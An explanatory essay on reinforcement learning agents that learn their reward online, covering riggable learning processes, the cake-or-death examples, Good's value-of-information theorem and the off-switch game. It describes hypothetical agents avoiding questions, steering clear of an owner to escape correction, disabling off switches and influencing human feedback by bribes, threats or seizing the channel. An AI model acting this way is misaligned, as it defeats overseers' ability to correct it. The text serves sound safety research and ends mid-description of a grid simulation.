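# Refusing to learn and pretending to know: reinforcement learning agents that control how they learn their own reward

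## What does it mean for an agent to learn its reward while acting on it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, gets better at a task by trial and error. A number, the reward, measures how well each attempt went. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that gets positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Over many attempts the robot settles into whatever behaviour collects the most reward in the long run.

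Programmers normally decide what earns reward before an agent starts acting. Some agents instead have to learn what earns reward, usually by asking people or watching them, while already acting to collect it. Such an agent can influence what it learns, and sometimes it scores higher by not asking a question, or by asking one whose answer it already has. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of these agents in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* and tried it on small simulated examples.

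Their vocabulary is small. The agent takes an action and receives an observation from its environment, then takes another action, and so on for a fixed number of turns. The sequence of actions and observations is a history. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, given the history so far. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each course of events: 1 for a mug in the sink at the end, say, and −1 for a mug in pieces. (Textbooks often add up small rewards turn by turn. Armstrong and colleagues attach one number to the complete history, which keeps the algebra short.)

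The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, which is the average reward over all possible histories, weighted by their probability. Words such as "refuse" and "prefer" are shorthand for what this policy does. For example, an agent refuses to ask a question when this policy doesn't include asking it.

### Why the reward has to be learned

Writing a reward function by hand often goes wrong, even though it sounds easy. The owner of the cleaning robot wants a clean house with everything where it belongs. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the programmer rewards the robot for reducing visible clutter, it may score well by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables. Armstrong and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which the designer starts with a simple stand-in for the real goal, sees the agent score highly in a way nobody intended, adds requirements,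 and tests again.

The alternative is to infer the reward function from people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes inverse reinforcement learning as recovering a reward function from data that an expert generates. Other methods ask people for judgements, and the best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces RLHF to problems that are hard to specify because people often cannot put their preferences into words. They can still say which of two answers they prefer.

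In the basic recipe Lambert sets out, developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. Next they collect people's preferences and train a reward model to represent them. Finally they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

### Learning in stages and learning on the job

In that recipe, people finish answering before the last step begins. The language model may still find answers that the reward model overrates. Lambert warns of this over-optimisation, since the reward model is at best a proxy for what people want. But as long as the developers don't change the reward model during the last step, nothing the language model does in that step can change how its answers are scored, so influencing the people who supplied the data would not raise its score.

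In online reward learning, the agent learns the reward function while acting to maximise it. This is useful because a person who stays involved can correct the reward function when the agent discovers an exploit, and because a robot that works in someone's home for years will meet situations that earlier questions didn't cover. Developers who repeat the staged cycle, collecting new judgements on each version of a model, are doing something between staged and online learning.

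The drawback is that the agent's reward now depends on the human's answer. If one answer leads to a reward function that yields high reward and another to one that yields low reward, the agent can gain by influencing the answer. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as the feedback becoming an optimisation target. Five years earlier, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) had listed some fairly ordinary ways to influence the feedback. A capable agent could choose whom to ask, ask when the person is tired, or use leading questions. In more extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten someone, or take over the communication channel and feed itself the answers.

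Armstrong argues that an agent with no reward until the learning is over would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. It therefore needs some reward in the meantime, and that reward affects how it goes about asking what its final reward should be.

### What counts as learning

An online agent learns both about the world and about which reward function counts. These two kinds of learning differ in what happens after a convenient mistake. A robot that would do better if the mug were on the near table gains nothing by falsely believing it is there, because it will go to the table and find no mug. But suppose the robot is learning whether its owner wants the mug washed or only moved out of sight, which is easier. If its design comes to count the easier reward function, for whatever reason, the robot is scored by that function, so the mistake doesn't lower its score. Armstrong made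 a related point in 2015, that an agent already has values when it is learning new ones, and the old values can affect how willing it is to learn.

A camera can show an agent where the mug is, but not which reward function ought to count. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, the post that introduced the 2020 paper, Armstrong compares this to David Hume's "is-ought problem", the difficulty of deriving what should be from what is. A designer has to supply a rule that connects the two, for example "if the owner says 'washed', then the washing function counts". Armstrong and colleagues call such a rule a learning process. It turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions.

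That definition is broad enough to cover both asking the owner and a rule by which the robot writes down a reward function of its own choosing and then obeys it. Armstrong grants in the post that it might make more sense to reserve the word "learning" for better-behaved rules. He kept the broad usage because people generally do describe asking a programmer as learning, and an agent can manipulate that process too.

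A coin flip illustrates how real learning differs from the other kind. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and leaves it on a rock, unseen. An observer's prior, the probability before any evidence, is 1/2 for heads. The posterior, the probability after looking, is 1 or 0. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average posterior is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, the same as the prior. A less reliable source changes the posteriors but not their average. If a passer-by reads the coin correctly four times out of five, a report of heads moves the observer to 0.8 and a report of tails to 0.2. The two reports are equally likely, so the average is again 1/2.

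The general rule is conservation of expected evidence: a probability must equal the average of the values it may take after new evidence. The proof, which Armstrong gives in the 2015 paper, takes one line. For a hypothesis *h* and an observation *o* that may or may not come, the average of the later probabilities is

P(*h* | *o*) · P(*o*) + P(*h* | not *o*) · P(not *o*) = P(*h* and *o*) + P(*h* and not *o*) = P(*h*).

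An observer who expects the evidence to raise a probability on balance should therefore have raised it already.

If the observer can turn the coin over before the last look, the updating rule doesn't change, and an observer who last sees heads is still certain of heads. But the average posterior probability of heads is now 1 for an observer who always turns the coin to heads and 0 for one who always turns it to tails. No single prior can match both, because the coin's final position depends on what the observer does. Armstrong uses the example because this case looks the same as the one where the observer can only look, when each is written as a prior and an update.

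Suppose heads selects one reward function and tails another. An agent that looks at the coin becomes certain which function applies, while one that doesn't look still assigns each a probability of 1/2. The average probability of each function is 1/2 either way, so looking changes how certain the agent will be without favouring either function. If the agent instead sets the coin by hand, it chooses its own reward function.

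### The child and the parents

Armstrong and colleagues use one example throughout their paper. A child is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor, and settles the matter by asking a parent. Each career has its own reward function. The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1, because the example assumes that a banker's rewards are easier to get. The child can ask the mother or the father. Either parent gives a definite answer, which the learning process treats as final. In a second version, the child is an agent on a small grid and can also walk straight to a career without asking anyone. Until it asks, each reward function has a weight of one half.

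| What has happened so far | Weight on the banker function | Weight on the doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| The child asked either parent and heard "banker" | 1 | 0 |
| The child asked either parent and heard "doctor" | 0 | 1 |
| The child asked nobody | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each parent may answer "banker" or "doctor", and the two may disagree, so there are four possible worlds. The child may hold any belief about which of the four it lives in.

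The child ranks its policies by a formula that applies to every agent of this kind:

value of a policy = Σ P(history | policy) × [ Σ P(reward function | history) × reward of that history ]

The outer sum runs over complete histories and the inner one over reward functions. The child scores each history the policy might produce under both reward functions and mixes the two scores in the proportions the table gives for the end of that history. It then averages the results over the histories. The mixing treats a banker's 10 and a doctor's 1 as amounts of the same thing. In *Value loading*, an early account of a formula with the same structure, Dewey already counted adding up different functions among the formula's difficulties.

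The formula uses two probabilities. The first, P(history | policy), includes the child's prediction of what a parent would say. The second, the reward weight, comes from the table. It is the probability that the learning process currently gives to a reward function, and it determines how much that reward counts. Suppose years of dinner conversations have made the child certain that both parents would say "doctor". The child then predicts that answer with probability 1, but its weight on the doctor function stays at 1/2 until it asks one of them, because the table changes the weight only when the child hears an answer.

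The child calculates correctly, is right about its parents, and follows its design exactly. In a 2012 forum post, *Cake, or death!*, Armstrong traced the fault to the design, in which the agent's confidence in a set of values changed when the programmers answered but not when it merely knew what they would answer. His 2014 follow-up, *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, described a better-designed agent, which values cake as soon as it knows a human would answer "cake", whether or not it asks.

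Once an agent's weights can differ from what it knows, three behaviours become possible. The agent can avoid a question when it expects an unwelcome answer, and so keep the weights it has. It can go to some trouble to ask a question when it expects a welcome answer, even though the answer will tell it nothing new. If it has some control over the source of the answer, it can also produce the answer that suits it and proceed as if it had learned something.

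The 2020 paper describes asking a pointless question as "learning" facts already known, and the quotation marks are the paper's own. The child who asks a question with a foregone answer already knows the answer, and only the weight has to change to match. In the reverse case, an agent treats an unsettled matter as known. It settles the answer for itself, and the weight goes to 1 although nobody has discovered anything. Armstrong and colleagues class this as deliberate manipulation of the learning process.

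### How the idea developed

The problem came out of a 2011 proposal for agents with better goals, in which Daniel Dewey described "value learners", agents that begin without a settled utility function (an older term, here much the same as a reward function) and learn one from experience. According to the forum post *Value learners and wireheading*, the agent assigns probabilities to several utility functions, considers every possible future sequence of actions and observations, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. For each possible future, it weights each utility function by the probability that function would have if that future came about. *Value loading*, which first appeared on the wiki of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, restated the idea in terms of possible worlds and noted as a weakness that the agent might be able to change the expected future probability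 of a utility function through its own actions.

Armstrong took up that weakness in the 2012 post, which describes an agent unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. His condition for a sound design was "conservation of expected correctness", which applies the coin rule to values. Neither acting nor failing to act may change the expected probability that a given utility function is the correct one. The 2014 post corrected the formula, which had treated inaction as a special baseline. In the corrected version, the expected probability should be the same for any two actions, including doing nothing.

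The 2015 workshop paper was the first to formalize the argument, and it renamed the condition "conservation of expected ethics". Armstrong then worked with Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau to restate the problem in terms of reinforcement learning, as he reported in *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*. Shane Legg joined them as a fourth author on the 2020 paper, which replaced the single condition with two properties of a learning process. A process is unriggable if its expected result is the same under every policy. It is uninfluenceable, which is a stricter property, if it only uncovers facts about the environment that the agent's actions cannot change. The four authors also trained simulated agents on the parent example, under several assumptions about what the mother and the father would say.

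## When does a rational agent want free information?

An agent that avoids free information seems to be making a mistake, because it could learn the answer and still do what it was going to do anyway. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that an agent that maximises expected utility expects to do at least as well if it collects free information before it chooses, and better if the information might change its choice. The size of this gain is called the value of information. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the theorem.

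The agents in Armstrong and colleagues' paper can refuse free information even when they calculate correctly, so at least one premise of the theorem must fail for them. Other agents refuse information for different reasons, and comparing them with these agents helps identify which premise fails here.

### Good's theorem

Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, and the chance of rain is 50%. Carrying it is worth 6 in the rain and 4 in the sun. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 8 in the sun. Without a forecast, carrying it is better, with an average of 5. With a reliable forecast, the person carries it on wet days for 6 and leaves it on dry days for 8, for an average of 7, so the forecast is worth 2.

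The general proof compares two quantities. Here *a* is an act, *e* is a possible piece of evidence, and EU(*a* | *e*) is the expected utility of *a* once the agent has seen *e*.

value of choosing now = max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) · EU(*a* | *e*)

value of learning first = Σ P(*e*) · [max over *a* of EU(*a* | *e*)]

Both sums run over the possible pieces of evidence, and they differ only in whether the maximum is taken outside the sum or inside it. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all the evidence it might have seen, while an agent that learns first can pick the best act for each piece. The last step, as Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, is that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

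The proof needs these premises:

- The information is free.
- The agent has the same options after learning as before.
- The agent's utility function stays fixed, so that an act in a given situation is worth the same whether or not the agent has learned anything.
- The agent maximises expected utility, both now and after learning.
- The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalisation. This means that its new probability for a hypothesis will be the one it already gave that hypothesis on the supposition that this evidence came.

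Each of these conditions can fail. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and, when the time comes to light it, explains that he lit it earlier to make sure it worked. The test used up the match, so he could no longer light it when he needed it. Skyrms also imagines a prisoner who expects a captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he sees. The prisoner has good reason not to look. Schwarz gives the example of a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. A free plot summary would tell the reader more about the novel but make it less enjoyable, so the reader does better to choose without it.

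Philosophers have found further exceptions in cases where someone predicts the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with a second box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. Skyrms argues that an agent that treats its own choices as evidence about the prediction will refuse an offer to look inside the closed box first. It knows that after looking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is a sign that the closed box is empty. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing Good's advice with the rule that one should make one's act depend on the answer to a question. Under that rule, looking first is rational only when it is a way to make the act depend on the answer.

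### The hotel and the off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) applied the same reasoning to a robot that a human may want to switch off. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. They asked whether a robot would still disable the switch if its goal were to satisfy a human's preferences and it was unsure what those were. They modelled this as a small assistance game, in which the human and the robot share a reward function that only the human knows.

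The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0, and the action is worth some amount that the human knows and the robot doesn't.

Stuart Russell, one of the four authors, later gave a numerical example, which the philosopher Neth retells in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). Rob, a robot assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60.

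The average of that range is 10, so booking at once is worth 10 and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first, Alice approves whenever the hotel is worth at least 0 to her. She approves with probability 0.6, because 60 of the 100 units in the range lie above zero, and the average value in those cases is 30. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. The extra 8 comes from the bookings Alice stops, which have a probability of 0.4 and would have been worth −20 to her on average.

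Asking is still slightly better when Rob is much more confident. With a range from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version. If the human always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse for the robot than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They describe the argument as exactly analogous to the theorem on the value of information, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is worth more than zero.

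This seemed important because uncertainty about a reward normally makes no difference to what a machine does. An agent that can learn nothing more about its reward can replace all the possible reward functions with their average and behave the same way. Uncertainty does make a difference when the robot has an off switch and treats a press as evidence about its reward. By its own standards, the robot then gains whenever a well-informed human switches it off, though it would gain nothing from staying exposed to lightning that might do the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that machines would be safer if their designers left them suitably unsure of their goals, and Russell took the result as a step towards what he calls provably beneficial AI.

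They also recognised that people make mistakes. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. To study such cases they gave the robot a bell-shaped belief about the action's value, with mean μ and variance σ², and let the human sometimes choose wrongly. The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's best alternative, is then

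gain = σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × P(the human overrules the robot's best guess).

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. If the slope is steep and the robot is very uncertain, the first term is large and the robot waits. If the human's choices depend little on the action's value, or the robot is already sure, the second term can outweigh the first.

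*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that a robot with no uncertainty should never wait for a human who makes random errors. Waiting gives a mixture of two values the robot already knows, and a mixture can't exceed the higher of the two. Making the robot as uncertain as possible isn't a solution, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants produces less value for the human.

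Giving the human more information can also make the robot ask less. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant can run a piece of code on someone's computer. The assistant sees the type of code, and the human sees something about the operating system. All six combinations are equally likely, and shutting the assistant down is worth 0.

| Operating system | Code of type A | Code of type B |
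|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, the best plan is for the assistant always to ask and for the human to approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the human sees the exact version, the best plan is for the assistant to run type A without asking and to ask only about type B. The human then knows that any request is about type B, and can refuse on 1.0 and approve on the other two versions. The average payoff rises to 4/3, and the assistant asks half as often. Both sides want the same outcome, and the assistant skips some questions to make the remaining ones more informative.

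### Agents that refuse free information

Neth gives two reasons why a robot like Rob might not defer to Alice. First, the robot might not value learning, because one of Good's premises about how it makes decisions or updates its beliefs could fail.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed an alternative to the premise that the agent maximises expected utility. Her risk-weighted expected utility lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The agent starts with the utility of an option's worst outcome. For each better outcome, it adds the gain in utility over the next-worst one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. In the simplest cautious version, the weight is that probability squared.

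*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) shows how such an agent comes to refuse evidence. The agent holds one of 100 lottery tickets and chooses between a safe option, which pays $1,000 whatever the ticket, and a gamble, which pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. Suppose the agent values each extra dollar equally. The gamble's expected value is $1,090, but the cautious agent values it at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1, so it takes the safe option.

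Now someone offers to tell the agent, for free, whether the ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the probability of winning $2,000 becomes 10/11. The gamble is then worth about 0.83 × 2,000, or 1,653, so the agent will switch to it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Hearing the answer therefore leads to the same payments as taking the gamble at the start. The agent values those payments at 990.1 and staying ignorant at 1,000, so it refuses the information.

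Buchak's explanation is that evidence can mislead. The agent might hear that its ticket is among the first eleven, switch to the gamble and then turn out to hold ticket 1. An agent that maximises expected utility always finds this risk worth taking, but a more cautious one may not. Campbell-Moore and Salow note that agents that can stick to a plan made in advance are an exception, since they can listen to the answer and still keep to the safe option. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of caution is rational. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs argue that only agents that maximise expected utility are rational, and Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that their arguments fail.

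The agent may also lack exact probabilities. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and a box contains a ball that is either black or white, with no indication of which. The agent can accept a bet that wins 3 if the coin shows heads and loses 2 if it shows tails, which has an expected value of 0.5. Then someone offers to tell the agent whether the coin and the ball "match", with heads matching black and tails matching white.

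If the agent learns that the coin and the ball match, the coin shows heads exactly when the ball is black, and the agent has no idea how likely that is. If it learns that they don't match, the coin shows heads exactly when the ball is white, and that probability is also unknown. Either answer replaces the agent's probability of 1/2 for heads with a range from 0 to 1. An agent that judges bets by the worst probability in the range will then decline the bet and get 0. By its own standard, it does better to accept the bet before learning whether they match.

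Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld examined such cases in 2008, including agents that would pay to avoid learning. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show that Good's theorem doesn't hold for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision theories for such agents. They acknowledge that the result depends on how one handles a sequence of decisions, which is controversial. These cases could also be taken as a reason to reject the worst-case rule.

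An agent with exact probabilities and the usual attitude to risk may still doubt that it will update correctly. Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that maximising expected utility can then require the agent to refuse free and relevant information. In the confident version of the hotel case, a small doubt is enough. Asking is worth 40.5 if Rob handles the answer properly. Suppose that, with probability *d*, a fault makes Rob take yes for no and no for yes, like the prisoner with the worm. With this fault, Rob would book only when Alice refuses, which is worth 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41*d* overall, which is less than the 40 from booking at once when *d* is more than about 1.2%.

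In the 2025 paper, Neth gives two reasons to expect such doubt in AI agents. First, exact conditionalisation is computationally intractable in general, so real machines would at best approximate it. Second, a sufficiently advanced machine would probably recognise that it is a physical system whose updating could go wrong. His argument concerns agents that follow decision rules of this kind, and he grants that nothing in the design of current AI systems obviously corresponds to such rules.

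Economists have studied agents that don't trust their own later choices. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) consider a person deciding how much to consume of something that may harm them later. The person can learn the size of the harm for free but has time-inconsistent preferences, which means the weight they give to later consequences changes as the moment of choice arrives.

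In a simplified example, someone is thinking on Monday about a treat available on Tuesday. It will give them 4 units of pleasure, then cause either 6 or 14 units of harm on Wednesday, with equal probability. On Monday the person weighs pleasure and harm equally, so they would rather skip the treat in both cases. By Tuesday the pleasure is immediate, and they count the later harm at half its size. Without information, the expected harm of 10 counts as 5, which still outweighs the pleasure. But if they have learned that the harm is 6, it counts as only 3, and they take the treat. So on Monday the person has a good reason not to find out how large the harm will be.

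Carrillo and Mariotti show that a person may stop learning because they can't commit to their future choices, and that when this happens they are always better off than they would be with complete learning. Ignorance can also serve as an excuse. In the experiment in *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, 58% of participants chose to ignore free information about the calories in a restaurant-style meal, and those at risk then ate significantly more calories.

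### When the answer may be wrong

Neth's second objection applies even to an agent that meets all of Good's premises. In the original game, Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. Neth instead assumes that it is misleading with a small probability ε, whatever her preferences are. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically.

In the confident case, asking is then worth 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5, or 40.5 − 41ε. This is the same expression as for a fault in Rob's updating, so booking without asking is again better when ε is above about 1.2%.

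Rob still has no reason to avoid the information itself. But deferring means obeying Alice's answer as well as hearing it, so Rob can't book after she refuses. If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, then after a "no" there is still about a 16% chance that she wants the hotel. Booking would gain her 45 on average if she does and lose her 5 if she doesn't, so its expected value is about 2.8. If Rob could listen and then choose freely, it would book regardless of Alice's answer. Good's theorem supports listening to people, but it doesn't show that an agent should let them decide.

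Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a related gap in their own model, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective. They warned that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn about the objective from those sources and then decide for itself.

How much error Rob can tolerate depends heavily on how uncertain it is. In Russell's original example, with a range from −40 to 60, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε for asking and 10 for booking at once, so Rob should ask unless more than about 31% of Alice's answers are misleading. The kind of error matters too. Neth assumes a wrong answer is equally likely whatever is at stake, while the human in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model errs mostly when the stakes are low. Under their formula, Alice can be wrong about 8% of the time in the confident hotel case before Rob does better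 by not asking.

Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer to an unreliable answer, provided Rob's initial beliefs about Alice are reasonable. But the game was meant to remove the need to specify a machine's goals correctly, and it may be just as hard to specify the right initial beliefs about human preferences. He borrows Russell's example of a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough that people would approve, and doubts their answers enough, it will go ahead without asking. Neth adds that one such failure could be irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common in ordinary life to assume failures would be extremely rare.

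He concludes that attempts to prove a machine beneficial face a dilemma. Strong assumptions lead to interesting guarantees but may not hold for many real machines, while weaker ones cover more machines but prove much less. This is a good argument against a guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often a machine would fail to defer. The hotel figures suggest that a machine with substantial uncertainty could still defer to a human who makes a good many mistakes.

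### The premise that a reward learner breaks

Throughout the hotel example, Rob is trying to satisfy preferences that Alice already has. Her answer can improve or mislead his estimate of those preferences, but it doesn't change them. For an online reward learner, the answer may change the reward function that its design uses to score it, so the premise of a fixed utility function can fail. The person in the treat example also has different standards on Monday and Tuesday, but that change happens whether or not they learn anything.

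Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds however the evidence arrives, as long as the agent's probabilities obey conservation of expected evidence, the rule from the coin example. The proof stops working where that rule fails. For a reward learner, the reward weights have to obey the same rule. If the weights it expects to have after asking average out to its present weights, asking doesn't change the average value of any fixed course of action, so choosing after asking is at least as good on average as choosing before.

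The child who is certain that both parents will say "doctor" doesn't satisfy this condition, because asking can only raise its weight on the doctor function. Asking would lower the value the child's design gives to a banking career, even though the child would learn nothing new about banking or its parents. The two lines of Good's proof would then use different utility functions, so the theorem no longer gives the child a reason to ask.

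## Why would an agent refuse to ask what its reward is?

A reward learner can refuse to ask a question, even when asking carries no penalty, for either of two reasons. It may score its later actions with the wrong reward function, which is a mistake in the calculation. Or it may score them correctly and still do better by not asking, which is a fault in the learning process. Armstrong distinguished the two with a pair of examples called "cake or death", after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard.

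### Cake or death

An agent doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people. One reward function gives it 1 for each cake, the other gives it 1 for each death, and each has a weight of 1/2. The agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask its programmer which function is correct. Asking carries no penalty, and the answer would remove the agent's uncertainty.

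A death earns no more than a cake in this example, but deaths are easier to produce. A comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* says this is because true human values are complex and hard to maximise, while many other values are much easier.

If the agent doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because it expects a reward of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for them and only 0.5 for baking a cake. If it asks, it is equally likely to hear either answer. It will bake one cake after "cake" and cause three deaths after "death". A naive agent rates both outcomes by its current mixture of reward functions, so the cake is worth 0.5 and the deaths are worth 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

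The naive calculation is mistaken because it counts a cake as 0.5, even though an agent that has heard "cake" will value it at 1. Armstrong describes this as using present values to assess the actions of a future self that will have different values. The person who avoided learning how harmful a treat was had a similar problem, since on Monday they used their current standards to judge a choice they would make by Tuesday's standards.

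No answer can make asking worthwhile for the naive agent, because it already plans to do whatever scores highest under its present mixture. An answer either leaves that plan unchanged or replaces it with one that scores no higher under the same mixture. Even if the agent is certain to hear "death", it does only as well by asking as by not asking.

The formula from the first section gives each complete history its own reward weights. The naive version replaces these with the weights the agent expects given its evidence so far and its next action. If the agent asks, the expected weights are 1/2 each, because it doesn't know which answer it will hear, and the calculation uses those same weights whichever answer it gets. Armstrong warns that this error is obvious in a toy example but easy to make without noticing. He finds that Dewey's 2011 proposal mixes the two versions.

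### A robot that avoids its owner

A delivery robot can make the same mistake with a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning. The robot has to take an item from a store to its owner. The owner's past behaviour suggests a 60% chance that the item should go to their home and a 40% chance that it should go to their office. The right destination is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. At each moment, the robot works out which reward functions fit its observations so far and acts to maximise their weighted sum.

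One route home passes a restaurant where the owner is having lunch. If the owner sees the robot heading for the wrong place, they can say so and the robot will change course, so this route guarantees a correct delivery. But the robot compares routes using its present weights, which value going home at 0.6 and going to the office at 0.4. Going home unseen is therefore worth 0.6. If the robot passes the restaurant, there is a 60% chance that it will carry on home and a 40% chance that it will end up at the office, which gives an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The robot would therefore accept a detour that reduces its reward by up to 0.08 to avoid the owner.

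A robot that acts only on the most likely reward function has a stronger reason to stay away. It rates a home delivery at 1 and an office delivery at 0, so the 40% chance of a correction lowers its expected reward by 0.4.

Making the robot less responsive or less far-sighted doesn't help much. If it ignores what the owner says, it has no reason to avoid the restaurant, but it will deliver the item to the house even if the owner protests. If it fails to foresee that its own reward function may change, it won't make an effort to avoid the owner or to consult them.

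One solution is to let the robot learn preferences about how it does its work. The owner would presumably object to a robot that avoided them, and the robot could predict this as easily as it predicts where they want the item. The other solution is to score each course of events by the reward function that all the evidence will support at the end, including future feedback. Passing the restaurant is then worth 1 and going home unseen is worth 0.6, so the robot gains 0.4 by letting the owner see it. This gain is the ordinary value of information, as in Good's theorem.

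### Why the first repair leaves a second fault

The second solution also works for the naive cake-or-death agent. If it hears "cake", it will bake one cake and value it at 1. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths and value them at 3. Asking is therefore worth 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for not asking, so the agent asks.

Now suppose the agent has worked out from earlier evidence that the programmer will say "cake". Asking leads to one cake, worth 1. Not asking leaves both weights at 1/2, so three deaths are still worth 1.5, and the agent again prefers not to ask.

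| How the agent scores later actions | Answer it expects | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its present weights | Either, at even odds | 1 | 1.5 |
| By its weights at the end | Either, at even odds | 2 | 1.5 |
| By its weights at the end | "Cake" for certain | 1 | 1.5 |

The repair changes which weights the agent uses to score a future, but not how the learning process sets them. If the agent never asks, the weights are still 1/2 each at the end, however sure it is of the answer. Three deaths are then worth 1.5 by the standard its designers gave it, so the calculation contains no further mistake.

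The second fault is easy to miss because it causes no trouble when the two answers are equally likely. In that case, asking doesn't change the average weights. If the chance of "cake" is *p*, asking is worth *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*, and the agent refuses only when *p* is above 3/4.

A comment under *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* compares the agent to a child who takes a cookie without asking their mother, because she would say it was wrong. Armstrong compares the agent's preference for ignorance to plausible deniability.

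A forum exchange titled *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* describes both faults in the delivery robot. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for the assistance game.) One participant proposes multiplying each reward function by an indicator, a number that is 1 if the function applies and 0 if it doesn't. This fixes the naive fault, because the robot now scores an office delivery by the office function when that function applies. But the designer still has to define the indicators, which can introduce the second fault.

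Suppose the indicators depend on what the owner says, with the weights staying at 60% and 40% until the owner speaks. The robot is certain that the owner would say "office", and the trip there uses energy worth 0.5. Passing the restaurant then earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while going home unseen earns 0.6. So the robot avoids its owner again, this time without miscalculating.

The other participant in the exchange doubted that anyone would write down such a model. They thought it far more natural to treat the owner's wishes as hidden but fixed in advance, and the owner's words as evidence of them.

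### What counts as a world?

*Cake, or death!* describes three possible worlds, one where the agent asks and hears "cake", one where it asks and hears "death", and one where it doesn't ask. A commenter raised a related objection, that if the agent knows the programmer would say "cake", it should already be able to conclude that it is in the first world. The reply was that an agent that doesn't ask is in the third world, whatever the programmer would have said.

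The commenter used "world" in a different sense, to mean a specification of what would happen under each strategy the agent might choose. The example then has only two worlds, one where the programmer would say "cake" if asked and one where they would say "death", and the agent can be in either even if it never asks. If the cake function is correct throughout the first world, an agent that knows it is in that world values deaths at 0. It bakes a cake and gets 1 whether or not it asks, so it has no reason to avoid the question.

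The problem does go away under the commenter's definition, but the designer has to choose that definition. A learning process, as Armstrong and colleagues define it, works from the complete history, which records the answers the agent received but not those it could have received. A rule that uses only the recorded answers therefore treats every unasked question the same way, even if the agent knows what the answer would have been. To get the commenter's version, the designer has to make the rule depend on a prediction of what the programmer would say.

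### The child on the grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the second fault in a simulation of the child choosing between banking and medicine. The child is a robot on a grid four squares wide and three high. It starts in the middle row, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. A pile of money lies just to the north and a stethoscope just to the south.

The banker function gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 for every move. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object, walks into a wall or has made ten moves. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square. As before, the weights stay at 1/2 each until the first answer, which is final.

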